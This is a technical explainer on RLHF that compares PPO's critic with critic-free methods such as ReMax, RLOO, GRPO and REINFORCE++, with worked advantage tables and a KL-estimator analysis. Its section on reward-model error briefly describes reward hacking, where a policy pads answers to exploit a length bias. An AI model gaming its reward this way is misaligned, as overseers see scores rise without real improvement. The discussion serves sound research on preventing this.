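# Critic-Free RLHF Compared with PPO: Robustness to Prompts and Reward-Model Error

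## How RLHF with PPO works and what the critic is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from the comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. The method suits goals that are hard to specify but easy to recognise, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of three parts of post-training, along with imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a rule or checker decides whether an answer is correct.

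For years, the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network, the critic, alongside the language model. ReMax, RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ drop the critic and compare rewards directly. This makes training cheaper and simpler, and some of the papers introducing these methods also claim that it makes training more robust to the choice of prompts and to errors in the reward model. Readers need to know what the critic contributes and what "robust" might mean to judge that claim.

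### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that has already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, using answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for written demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons between answers, and 31,000 more, without human labels, for reinforcement learning.

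The comparisons train the reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, links these numbers to people's choices. If $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

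Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring either answer, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people really made:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistent raters. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise, and picks the answer with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly when the noise for each answer is drawn independently from the bell-like Gumbel distribution.

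This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ doesn't change the loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note more generally, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted their finished reward model so that the human-written reference summaries scored zero on average. This shift sets one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the constant for each post undetermined.

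### One training step

From here on, "policy" means the language model under training. A training step begins when the program draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy samples an answer, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The reward model then reads the prompt with the finished answer and returns a score. Meanwhile a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning, the reference model, computes how probable the same answer was under the original weights. The program subtracts a penalty for any drift:

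$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model. Finally, the program changes the weights to make answers with a high $R$ more probable, then starts the next batch.

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in the penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The aim of the whole procedure is therefore

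$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is usually small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most runs. At that value, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.15 points for an answer that is twenty times as probable as under the reference model.

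Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores are much less reliable elsewhere. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) call the penalty crucial because the text loses coherence when a policy is optimized for the reward model's score without it.

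PPO assigns rewards per token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the program can compute the KL penalty for each token separately. The reward model scores only the complete answer, and the program assigns that score to the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives an example in which the final token receives 4.50 and every other token receives only its KL penalty. The score therefore tells the policy whether the whole answer was good, but not directly which part made it so.

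### The policy gradient and the baseline

How does the program turn a reward into a change of weights? It cannot differentiate through the reward model's verdict on sampled text, but it does not have to. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an expectation over sampled answers:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

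(The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this adds averages to zero.) The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes answer $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. This is the policy gradient, and the basic algorithm that uses it is called REINFORCE.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight and two possible answers, each with probability one half. The first answer earns a reward of 11 and the second earns 10. Raising the weight makes the first answer more likely, so the direction factor is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Sampling the first answer gives a gradient estimate of 5.5, and sampling the second gives −5.0. The true gradient is the average of the two, 0.25, so either sample alone is off by 5.25.

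Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward cures most of this. With $b = 10.5$ the first answer has +0.5 left and the second −0.5, and either sample now gives exactly 0.25. The average has not moved, and for a baseline that depends only on the prompt it never does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

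The probabilities of all answers add up to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero. The argument works only if the baseline $b$ is the same for every answer the policy might have sampled. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove the token-by-token version, in which the baseline may depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on the token whose probability the update changes.

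The reward after this subtraction is the advantage. A positive advantage means the answer did better than expected, so the update makes it more probable. PPO and critic-free methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

### PPO's clipped update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The goal was to take several gradient steps on each batch of data. Doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large updates. According to Lambert, one to four steps per batch is common in language-model training.

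After the first of those steps the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token $y_t$, where $s_t$ stands for the prompt and the tokens before it and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that sampled the batch:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

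$A_t$ is the advantage of the token, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and has a positive advantage, the objective increases as its probability rises to 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller of the two and stays constant, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the probability falls below 0.08.

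The minimum matters in the opposite case, when updates to other tokens have lowered the good token's probability, say from 0.10 to 0.07, a ratio of 0.7. Clipping alone would replace 0.7 with 0.8 and leave no gradient to raise the probability again. The minimum selects the unclipped term, which keeps that gradient. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic estimate because it ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

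Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy. Clipping measures change from the policy that generated the current batch of answers. This reference point resets with each batch, so the policy can still move far from the original model over thousands of batches. The KL penalty measures distance from the original model throughout training. Clipping doesn't depend on the critic, and GRPO and REINFORCE++ keep it.

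### The critic and the parameter lambda

PPO computes $A_t$ using the critic, or value model. This network takes the prompt and a partial answer and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. Training reduces the squared error between each prediction and the reward that followed. Stiennon and colleagues started the critic from a copy of the reward model and kept its weights separate from the policy's, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses the same setup and compares the trained critic to a reward model that scores every token.

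With such predictions one can ask after each token whether things now look better or worse than a moment ago. If $r_t$ is the reward credited to token $t$, the change is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper, adds up these changes from token $t$ onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

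The parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the critic's predictions replace the answer's actual reward. The general formula also has a factor $\gamma$ that discounts delayed rewards, but RLHF normally sets it to 1. In a three-token example that ignores the KL penalties, the reward model gives the answer a score of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.2 before the third.

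| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reward credited to the token | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, so each token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction before that token, and the critic serves only as a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, the second token's advantage is negative because the critic's prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.2 after it. If the critic was right, the second token was a mistake that the third token corrected, and PPO correctly penalizes it within a good answer; otherwise, PPO penalizes a harmless token.

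Schulman and colleagues show that GAE with $\lambda = 1$ gives an unbiased but high-variance gradient, however poor the critic is. Lower values rely more on the critic to reduce the variance, and they introduce bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. They regard bias as the worse problem, since more samples average out noise but don't correct the bias.

Over long answers, even a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 makes advantage estimates depend heavily on the critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a score that arrives 100 tokens later enters a token's advantage with a weight of about 0.006, so nearly all the information about the final score reaches the early tokens' advantages through the critic's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that reducing variance this way is worthwhile for language models. They argue that these models suffer less from variance than a robot controller that starts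 from random weights, because they begin reinforcement learning already well trained.

The critic also takes up a lot of memory. PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic. In the summarisation work, the policy, reward model and critic were all the same size, so a policy of 6.7 billion parameters meant about 27 billion in total. The policy and the critic take up more memory than the other two because training them requires storing gradients and optimiser state as well as weights. A run without a KL penalty, however, needs no reference model, and a run on verifiable rewards can use a checking program in place of the reward model.

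### What robustness to prompts can mean

The paper that introduced REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and Shen, 2025) mentions robustness to both prompts and reward models in its subtitle. It uses "robustness" for several properties, and a method could easily have one of them but lack another.

Hu and colleagues claim that methods with a separate baseline for each prompt, such as RLOO and GRPO, need carefully chosen prompts and that their own method does not. Raw collections of prompts contain near-duplicates, requests that any model can handle and requests that none can, so developers commonly filter them. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and accepted at most 200 from any one user. The remaining prompts were still unevenly spread across tasks. In their comparison data, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, and only 4.2% asked for a summary. A natural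 way to test the claim is to train the same policy on filtered and unfiltered prompt sets while keeping everything else the same.

A language model has to handle prompts that were not in its training set, whereas a game-playing program in classical reinforcement learning trains and performs in the same game. The more the new prompts differ from the training prompts, the harder this is. InstructGPT was tested on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, which is a fairly mild change. Training on general requests and then testing on mathematics or programming is a much larger one.

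Another property is how well a method copes with few training prompts. A policy trained repeatedly on the same thirty questions can memorise the answers and raise its reward without learning anything more widely useful. Experimenters usually detect this by testing on unseen prompts, so the same experiment tends to involve both this property and generalisation. But a poor result after training on thirty questions is little evidence of how well a method generalises from thirty thousand.

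### What robustness to reward-model error can mean

It helps to split the reward model's score into parts:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y) + c(x) + s(x,y).$$

Here $r^*$ is the real quality of the answer, $\varepsilon$ is random error, $c$ is an offset that differs by prompt, and $s$ is systematic error.

Random error in a reward model's scores averages to zero across answers and favours no feature of them. Some of it comes from the raters. In the summarisation work, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. A reward model is a fixed function that gives the same answer the same score each time, so its error varies randomly across answers but not between scorings of the same answer. Adding new noise to every reward in an experiment therefore creates a somewhat easier problem, because that noise averages out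 when the policy repeats an answer, while a frozen model's chance overestimate of an answer persists and the policy can find it.

The offset arises because the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on $c(x)$. A reward model might score answers to requests for poems between 3 and 4, and equally good answers to tax questions between −2 and −1. The ranking within each prompt is correct, but if an algorithm compares rewards between prompts, a mediocre poem looks far better than excellent tax advice. A baseline that depends on the prompt removes the offset, and an accurate critic is such a baseline.

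Systematic error favours some feature of the answer, often its length. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at the largest model size. Some of that third may reflect real quality, since a longer summary can include more of the post. But if a reward model overvalues length itself, a policy can increase its reward by padding. This is called reward hacking, where the reward rises while real quality stays the same or falls.

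Collecting more samples does not reduce systematic error, because the error has the same sign every time. The critic is not an independent check, because it learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistakes. The standard defence is the KL penalty, which *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a widely used training library, describes as a way to prevent over-optimisation. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit the reward model's flaws, but it does not remove them. The training reward does not reveal the problem either, because it rises whether the answers are improving or only getting longer. To distinguish the two, an experiment needs a gold reward, which is a more trusted measure of quality that was not used in training, such as new human judgements.

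## How ReMax, RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ do without a critic

A critic is most useful when attempts take a long time to finish. A program learning to play Go or control a robot may need a long simulation to find out how an attempt ends, and the same actions can end differently by chance, so a network that predicts the outcome saves a lot of work. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *ReMax* that little of this applies to language models. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters usually takes no more than three seconds to produce an answer and have it scored. The policy is the only source of randomness, since the next state is always the text so far plus the new token. The reward model scores only finished answers, so a critic has no intermediate rewards to add up. One can therefore estimate the expected reward for a prompt by generating answers to it and scoring them.

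Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the whole answer should count as a single action, rather than each token. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$ the update then follows

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = A(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),$$

with one advantage $A$ for every token. The critic-free methods all work roughly like this, although some of them vary the KL penalty from token to token. They give up any attempt to tell good tokens from bad ones within an answer. If a good answer contains a mistake that a later token corrects, the update makes the mistake more probable along with the rest, and only other answers without the correction can teach the policy otherwise. In return, no error in a critic's predictions can enter the advantage.

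### Baselines from one or two answers

The cheapest baseline is the average of all rewards since training began. If $R(x_s,y_s)$ is the reward at step $s$ and $S$ the number of steps so far, REINFORCE with a moving average uses

$$A = R(x,y) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x_s,y_s).$$

Using the average reward across prompts as the baseline requires only one answer per prompt and adds almost no computation. But because the baseline is the same for every prompt, an ordinary answer to an easy prompt beats it, while an excellent answer to a hard prompt may not.

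ReMax makes the baseline specific to the prompt by generating a second answer. The policy samples the first answer $y$ as usual, then writes another, $\hat{y}$, greedily, meaning that it picks the most probable token at every position. The advantage is the difference between their scores:

$$A = r(x,y) - r(x,\hat{y}).$$

An answer therefore counts as good if it scores higher than the one the policy would give without any randomness. This greedy answer depends on the prompt and the current weights but not on which $y$ the policy sampled, so using its reward as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The greedy answer also improves along with the policy. Li and colleagues first tried REINFORCE without a baseline on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward did not rise, which they attributed to the high variance of the gradients.

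ReMax generates and scores two answers per prompt but trains on only one. PPO generates one but trains two networks. In rough terms, an iteration takes

$$\text{PPO: } t_{\text{gen}} + 2\,t_{\text{backprop}}, \qquad \text{ReMax: } 2\,t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{backprop}},$$

so ReMax is faster whenever generating an answer takes less time than training on it. Li and colleagues timed both methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using four GPUs and moving some of the data out of GPU memory. PPO spent 5.1 seconds per iteration on generation and 52.9 on backpropagation, and ReMax spent 10.6 and 25.8. One pass over 45,000 samples took 6.0 hours with PPO and 2.8 with ReMax. The samples were 512 tokens long, however. Models trained to reason at length can write thousands of tokens per answer, and since they must produce these one after another, a second answer costs relatively more.

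### Baselines from a group of answers

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, samples $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the mean of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

RLOO leaves an answer's own reward out of its baseline, which keeps the baseline independent of that answer. Ahmadian and colleagues compare this baseline to a value function without parameters, estimated anew for each prompt at each step. RLOO also trains on every answer it samples, whereas ReMax discards the greedy answer after scoring it. However, RLOO spends more time on sampling.

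If $\bar R$ is the mean of all $k$ rewards, including the answer's own, a little algebra turns the formula into

$$A_i = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big).$$

RLOO's advantage is therefore the distance from the group mean times a constant, which is 4/3 for four answers.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from the 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, and became widely known through DeepSeek-R1. It also samples a group of answers, but divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

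$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant from 2025, leaves out the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k).$$

Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division of each answer's loss by the answer's length. Its baseline includes the answer's own reward, unlike RLOO's, but this only multiplies every advantage by $(k-1)/k$, as shown above.

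A method that needs $k$ answers per prompt processes fewer prompts for the same amount of generation. A batch of 1,024 answers covers 1,024 different prompts at $k=1$ but only 256 at $k=4$.

### Baselines from the whole batch

Hu and colleagues build REINFORCE++ around this trade-off. Its basic version can work with a single answer per prompt and compares each answer with everything else in the batch. The unnormalised advantage of token $t$ is the score minus the KL penalties from that token to the end of the answer:

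$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}, \qquad A_t^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}.$$

Apart from the division, this resembles REINFORCE with a moving average, but the average comes from the current batch instead of the whole of training. Hu and colleagues describe the method as PPO with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, and with batch-wide normalisation in place of the critic. They also limit rewards to a fixed range.

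For harder tasks such as multi-step reasoning, they offer a variant with a group baseline. It samples several answers, subtracts the group mean, and then normalises across the batch:

$$A'_i = r_i - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(r), \qquad A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A'_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A')+\epsilon}.$$

If every answer counts equally, the batch mean in this second step is already zero, because the differences from each group's mean add up to zero. The variant's advantage is therefore Dr. GRPO's advantage divided by one number shared by all prompts in the batch.

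### Two prompts, seven sets of advantages

Suppose a batch contains two prompts with four answers each. Prompt A is easy, and its answers score 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. Prompt B is hard, and its answers score −5, −3, −1 and 1. For REINFORCE, assume the moving average is −0.5, which is also the batch mean. For ReMax, assume the greedy answers score 1.0 on A and −1 on B. Without KL penalties, the advantages are as follows.

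| Method | A: 0.9 | A: 1.0 (two answers) | A: 1.1 | B: −5 | B: −3 | B: −1 | B: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, moving average | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.60 | −4.50 | −2.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| ReMax | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −4.00 | −2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| RLOO | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | −4.00 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| GRPO | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
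| REINFORCE++, batch-wide | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | −2.06 | −1.15 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| REINFORCE++, group baseline | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | −1.90 | −0.63 | 0.63 | 1.90 |

These figures calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of answers. Some programs divide by one less than that number, which would lower GRPO's 1.41 and 1.34 to 1.22 and 1.16 without changing the pattern.

GRPO bases an answer's advantage on how its reward compares with the rest of its group, even when the differences are small. The best answer to A beats its group's mean by only 0.1 and the best answer to B by 3, yet A's gets the slightly larger advantage. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. For A that is only 0.07, so A's differences are multiplied by 14, while B's shrink to less than half. Whether this is desirable depends on what the differences mean. If the reward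 model's random error is around 0.1, the ranking of A's answers is mostly chance, and GRPO gives it as much weight as a reliable ranking. But if the reward model simply uses a narrower range of scores for prompts like A, GRPO corrects for this, while under the other methods such prompts have very little effect on training.

In RLOO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ with a group baseline, advantages scale with the reward differences among answers to the same prompt. In all three rows of the table, prompt B's best answer gets thirty times the advantage of prompt A's best. Within a batch, the three methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, which Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels by rescaling the gradients. Most of the remaining difference between the methods comes from how they handle clipping and the KL penalty. In all three, prompts with widely spread rewards dominate the update,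 which helps if the spread reflects real differences in quality and does harm if it comes from the reward model's errors.

The batch-wide divisor makes the size of A's advantages depend on the other prompts in the batch. Under REINFORCE++ with a group baseline, A's best answer gets an advantage of 0.06 when B is in the batch. If every prompt in the batch were like A, it would get 1.41, as under GRPO.

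In ReMax, the advantage also depends on the size of the reward difference, but the difference is measured from a single greedy answer. In the example, B's greedy answer scores one point above the group's mean, so only one of the four sampled answers has a positive advantage. A greedy answer with a different reward would have shifted all four advantages. The gradient is still correct on average, but the baseline is a less steady estimate of the expected reward than a mean over several answers.

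Plain batch-wide normalisation gives the most surprising figures. A's worst answer gets +0.64 and B's second best gets −0.23, so the update pushes towards a below-average answer to the easy prompt and away from an above-average answer to the hard one. The +0.64 is the sum of 0.69, which every answer to A receives because A's average reward is above the batch's, and −0.05 for being worse than A's average. Over many samples the shared 0.69 cancels out, as any baseline does, leaving a push away from the worst answer. In any single step, though, the 0.69 is noise, here fifteen times as large as the useful part. With one answer per prompt, nothing else in the batch offsets it.

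A prompt-dependent offset in the reward model causes the same problem. Suppose the reward model added 10 points to every answer to B, leaving the ranking within each prompt unchanged. RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ with a group baseline would produce the same advantages as before, and so would ReMax, because the greedy answer also gains 10 points. Under plain batch-wide normalisation, the advantage of B's worst answer would rise from −2.06 to +0.13, and that of A's best would fall from +0.73 to −0.89. The basic version of REINFORCE++ is therefore the least protected against this kind of reward-model error among the methods that came after REINFORCE. The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent such offsets, so they are realistic in learned reward models.

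When the answers in a group get similar rewards, the main danger with GRPO is that tiny and possibly meaningless differences count as much as large ones. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so as the standard deviation approaches zero, the factor multiplying these differences grows until $\epsilon$ limits it. Hu and colleagues' main complaint about GRPO is that the advantage itself explodes in this case, but it cannot, because the numerator shrinks along with the denominator. Among $k$ answers, no reward can lie more than $\sqrt{k-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.73 for four answers and 2.65 for eight. A batch-wide standard deviation changes far less from step to step, but it permits much larger individual advantages. In a batch of 1,024 answers, a single extreme reward could in principle get an advantage of 32.

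The formulas also give different advantages on tasks where a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are wrong, every method with a group baseline gives them an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Batch-wide normalisation without a group baseline still penalises them. If a quarter of the answers in the batch are correct, each wrong answer gets −0.58, including these eight. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason for their group-baseline variant. In tasks where the model calls tools over several turns, a large share of the samples are uninformative failures, and they report that subtracting the group mean keeps these from destabilising training.

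### Which methods keep the clipping

PPO's clipping limits how far the policy can move while it trains repeatedly on the same batch. ReMax takes only one gradient step per batch, so the policy being trained is the same one that generated the answers. The probability ratio is therefore exactly 1, and clipping would have no effect. Dropping both clipping and the critic removes several settings that PPO users have to tune, including the clipping range, $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

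Ahmadian and colleagues leave clipping out of REINFORCE and RLOO because it had little effect in their PPO runs. It affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off for both the policy and the critic made no meaningful difference to learning. They infer that a fine-tuned language model changes slowly from one iteration to the next. These results may not hold for runs that take many more steps per batch.

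GRPO, Dr. GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE++ keep PPO's clipped objective and replace only the advantage. The clipping allows them to reuse a batch for several updates. RLOO and GRPO, in their original recipes, therefore differ in clipping as well as in whether they divide by the standard deviation.

### Where the KL penalty goes

Lambert calls a KL penalty between the policy and a reference model the most popular safeguard against over-optimisation in RLHF as of 2026. When a run goes wrong, the model may repeat itself, switch languages, produce many special characters, or give easy-to-follow reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. The penalty's effectiveness against these failures depends on its mathematical form and on whether it is applied to the reward or the loss.

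PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, and REINFORCE and RLOO do the same for the answer as a whole. In ReMax, each token's penalty includes only its own log-probability ratio, so it doesn't count later departures from the reference model that the token leads to. The basic version of REINFORCE++ sums the ratios of the token and all later tokens. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it directly.

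Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare three expressions that programs use to estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $k_1$ is the logarithm in PPO's penalty. The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over the policy's own answers both equal the KL divergence, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages 1 when the two models can produce the same answers. $k_3$ is also never negative, and it varies less than $k_1$ from answer to answer while the two models are close. DeepSeek's researchers chose $k_3$ for GRPO for these reasons.

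Liu and colleagues object that a good estimate of the divergence can still make a bad loss, because training uses only its gradient. The clearest case is $k_1$ in the loss. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it disappears on differentiation and leaves only $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline's contribution to the gradient does, so the term adds noise and on average does nothing to hold the policy near the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reaches the same result and, like Liu and colleagues, finds that $k_1$ in the reward gives a correct gradient.

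Every version of the penalty multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the answer less probable, and a negative one makes it more probable. For $k_1$ in the reward, the coefficient is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the same coefficient, so $k_2$ in the loss is equivalent to $k_1$ in the reward as long as the answers come from the current policy. For $k_3$ in the loss, the coefficient is $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$.

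| Probability of the answer, compared with the reference model | k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times as high | 3.00 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Twice as high | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half as high | −0.69 | −1.00 | 1 |
| One twentieth | −3.00 | −19.00 | 1 |

When the policy and the reference model give an answer similar probabilities, $k_3$ behaves much like the correct penalty. When the policy's probability is far higher, the pull never exceeds 1. This matters for reward hacking, since answers that exploit the reward model are the ones whose probability training raises most. When the policy's probability is far lower, the pull becomes very strong and can destabilise the update. On average, $k_3$ in the loss follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, from the reference model to the policy, which mainly penalises the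 policy for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes a close resemblance of this kind at the level of single tokens, and finds that the gradient is also biased when $k_3$ is moved into the reward. The table treats a whole answer as one unit, but GRPO computes $k_3$ token by token. The two probabilities are usually much closer for single tokens, so differences as large as those in the outer rows should be uncommon.

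To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters on 7,300 problems with GRPO, changing only the KL term. Runs with $k_1$ in the loss behaved almost the same as runs without a penalty. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ restrained the policy, but $k_2$ kept it closer to the reference model and the rewards varied less. All runs used $\beta=0.5$, whereas Hu and colleagues used 0.001 in one of their mathematics experiments. The stronger effect of $k_2$ at equal $\beta$ doesn't show that it offers a better trade-off between reward and drift, because raising $\beta$ would strengthen $k_3$ too. REINFORCE++ with a group baseline puts $k_2$ in the loss based on this analysis, and the two papers share an author.

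A penalty in the loss has a further weakness when the program reuses a batch, because after the first update the answers no longer come from the current policy. PPO's probability ratio corrects for this change when the penalty is inside the reward, but a separate loss term needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues say programs commonly omit. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weighting that each form of the penalty needs to produce an exact gradient on these older answers.

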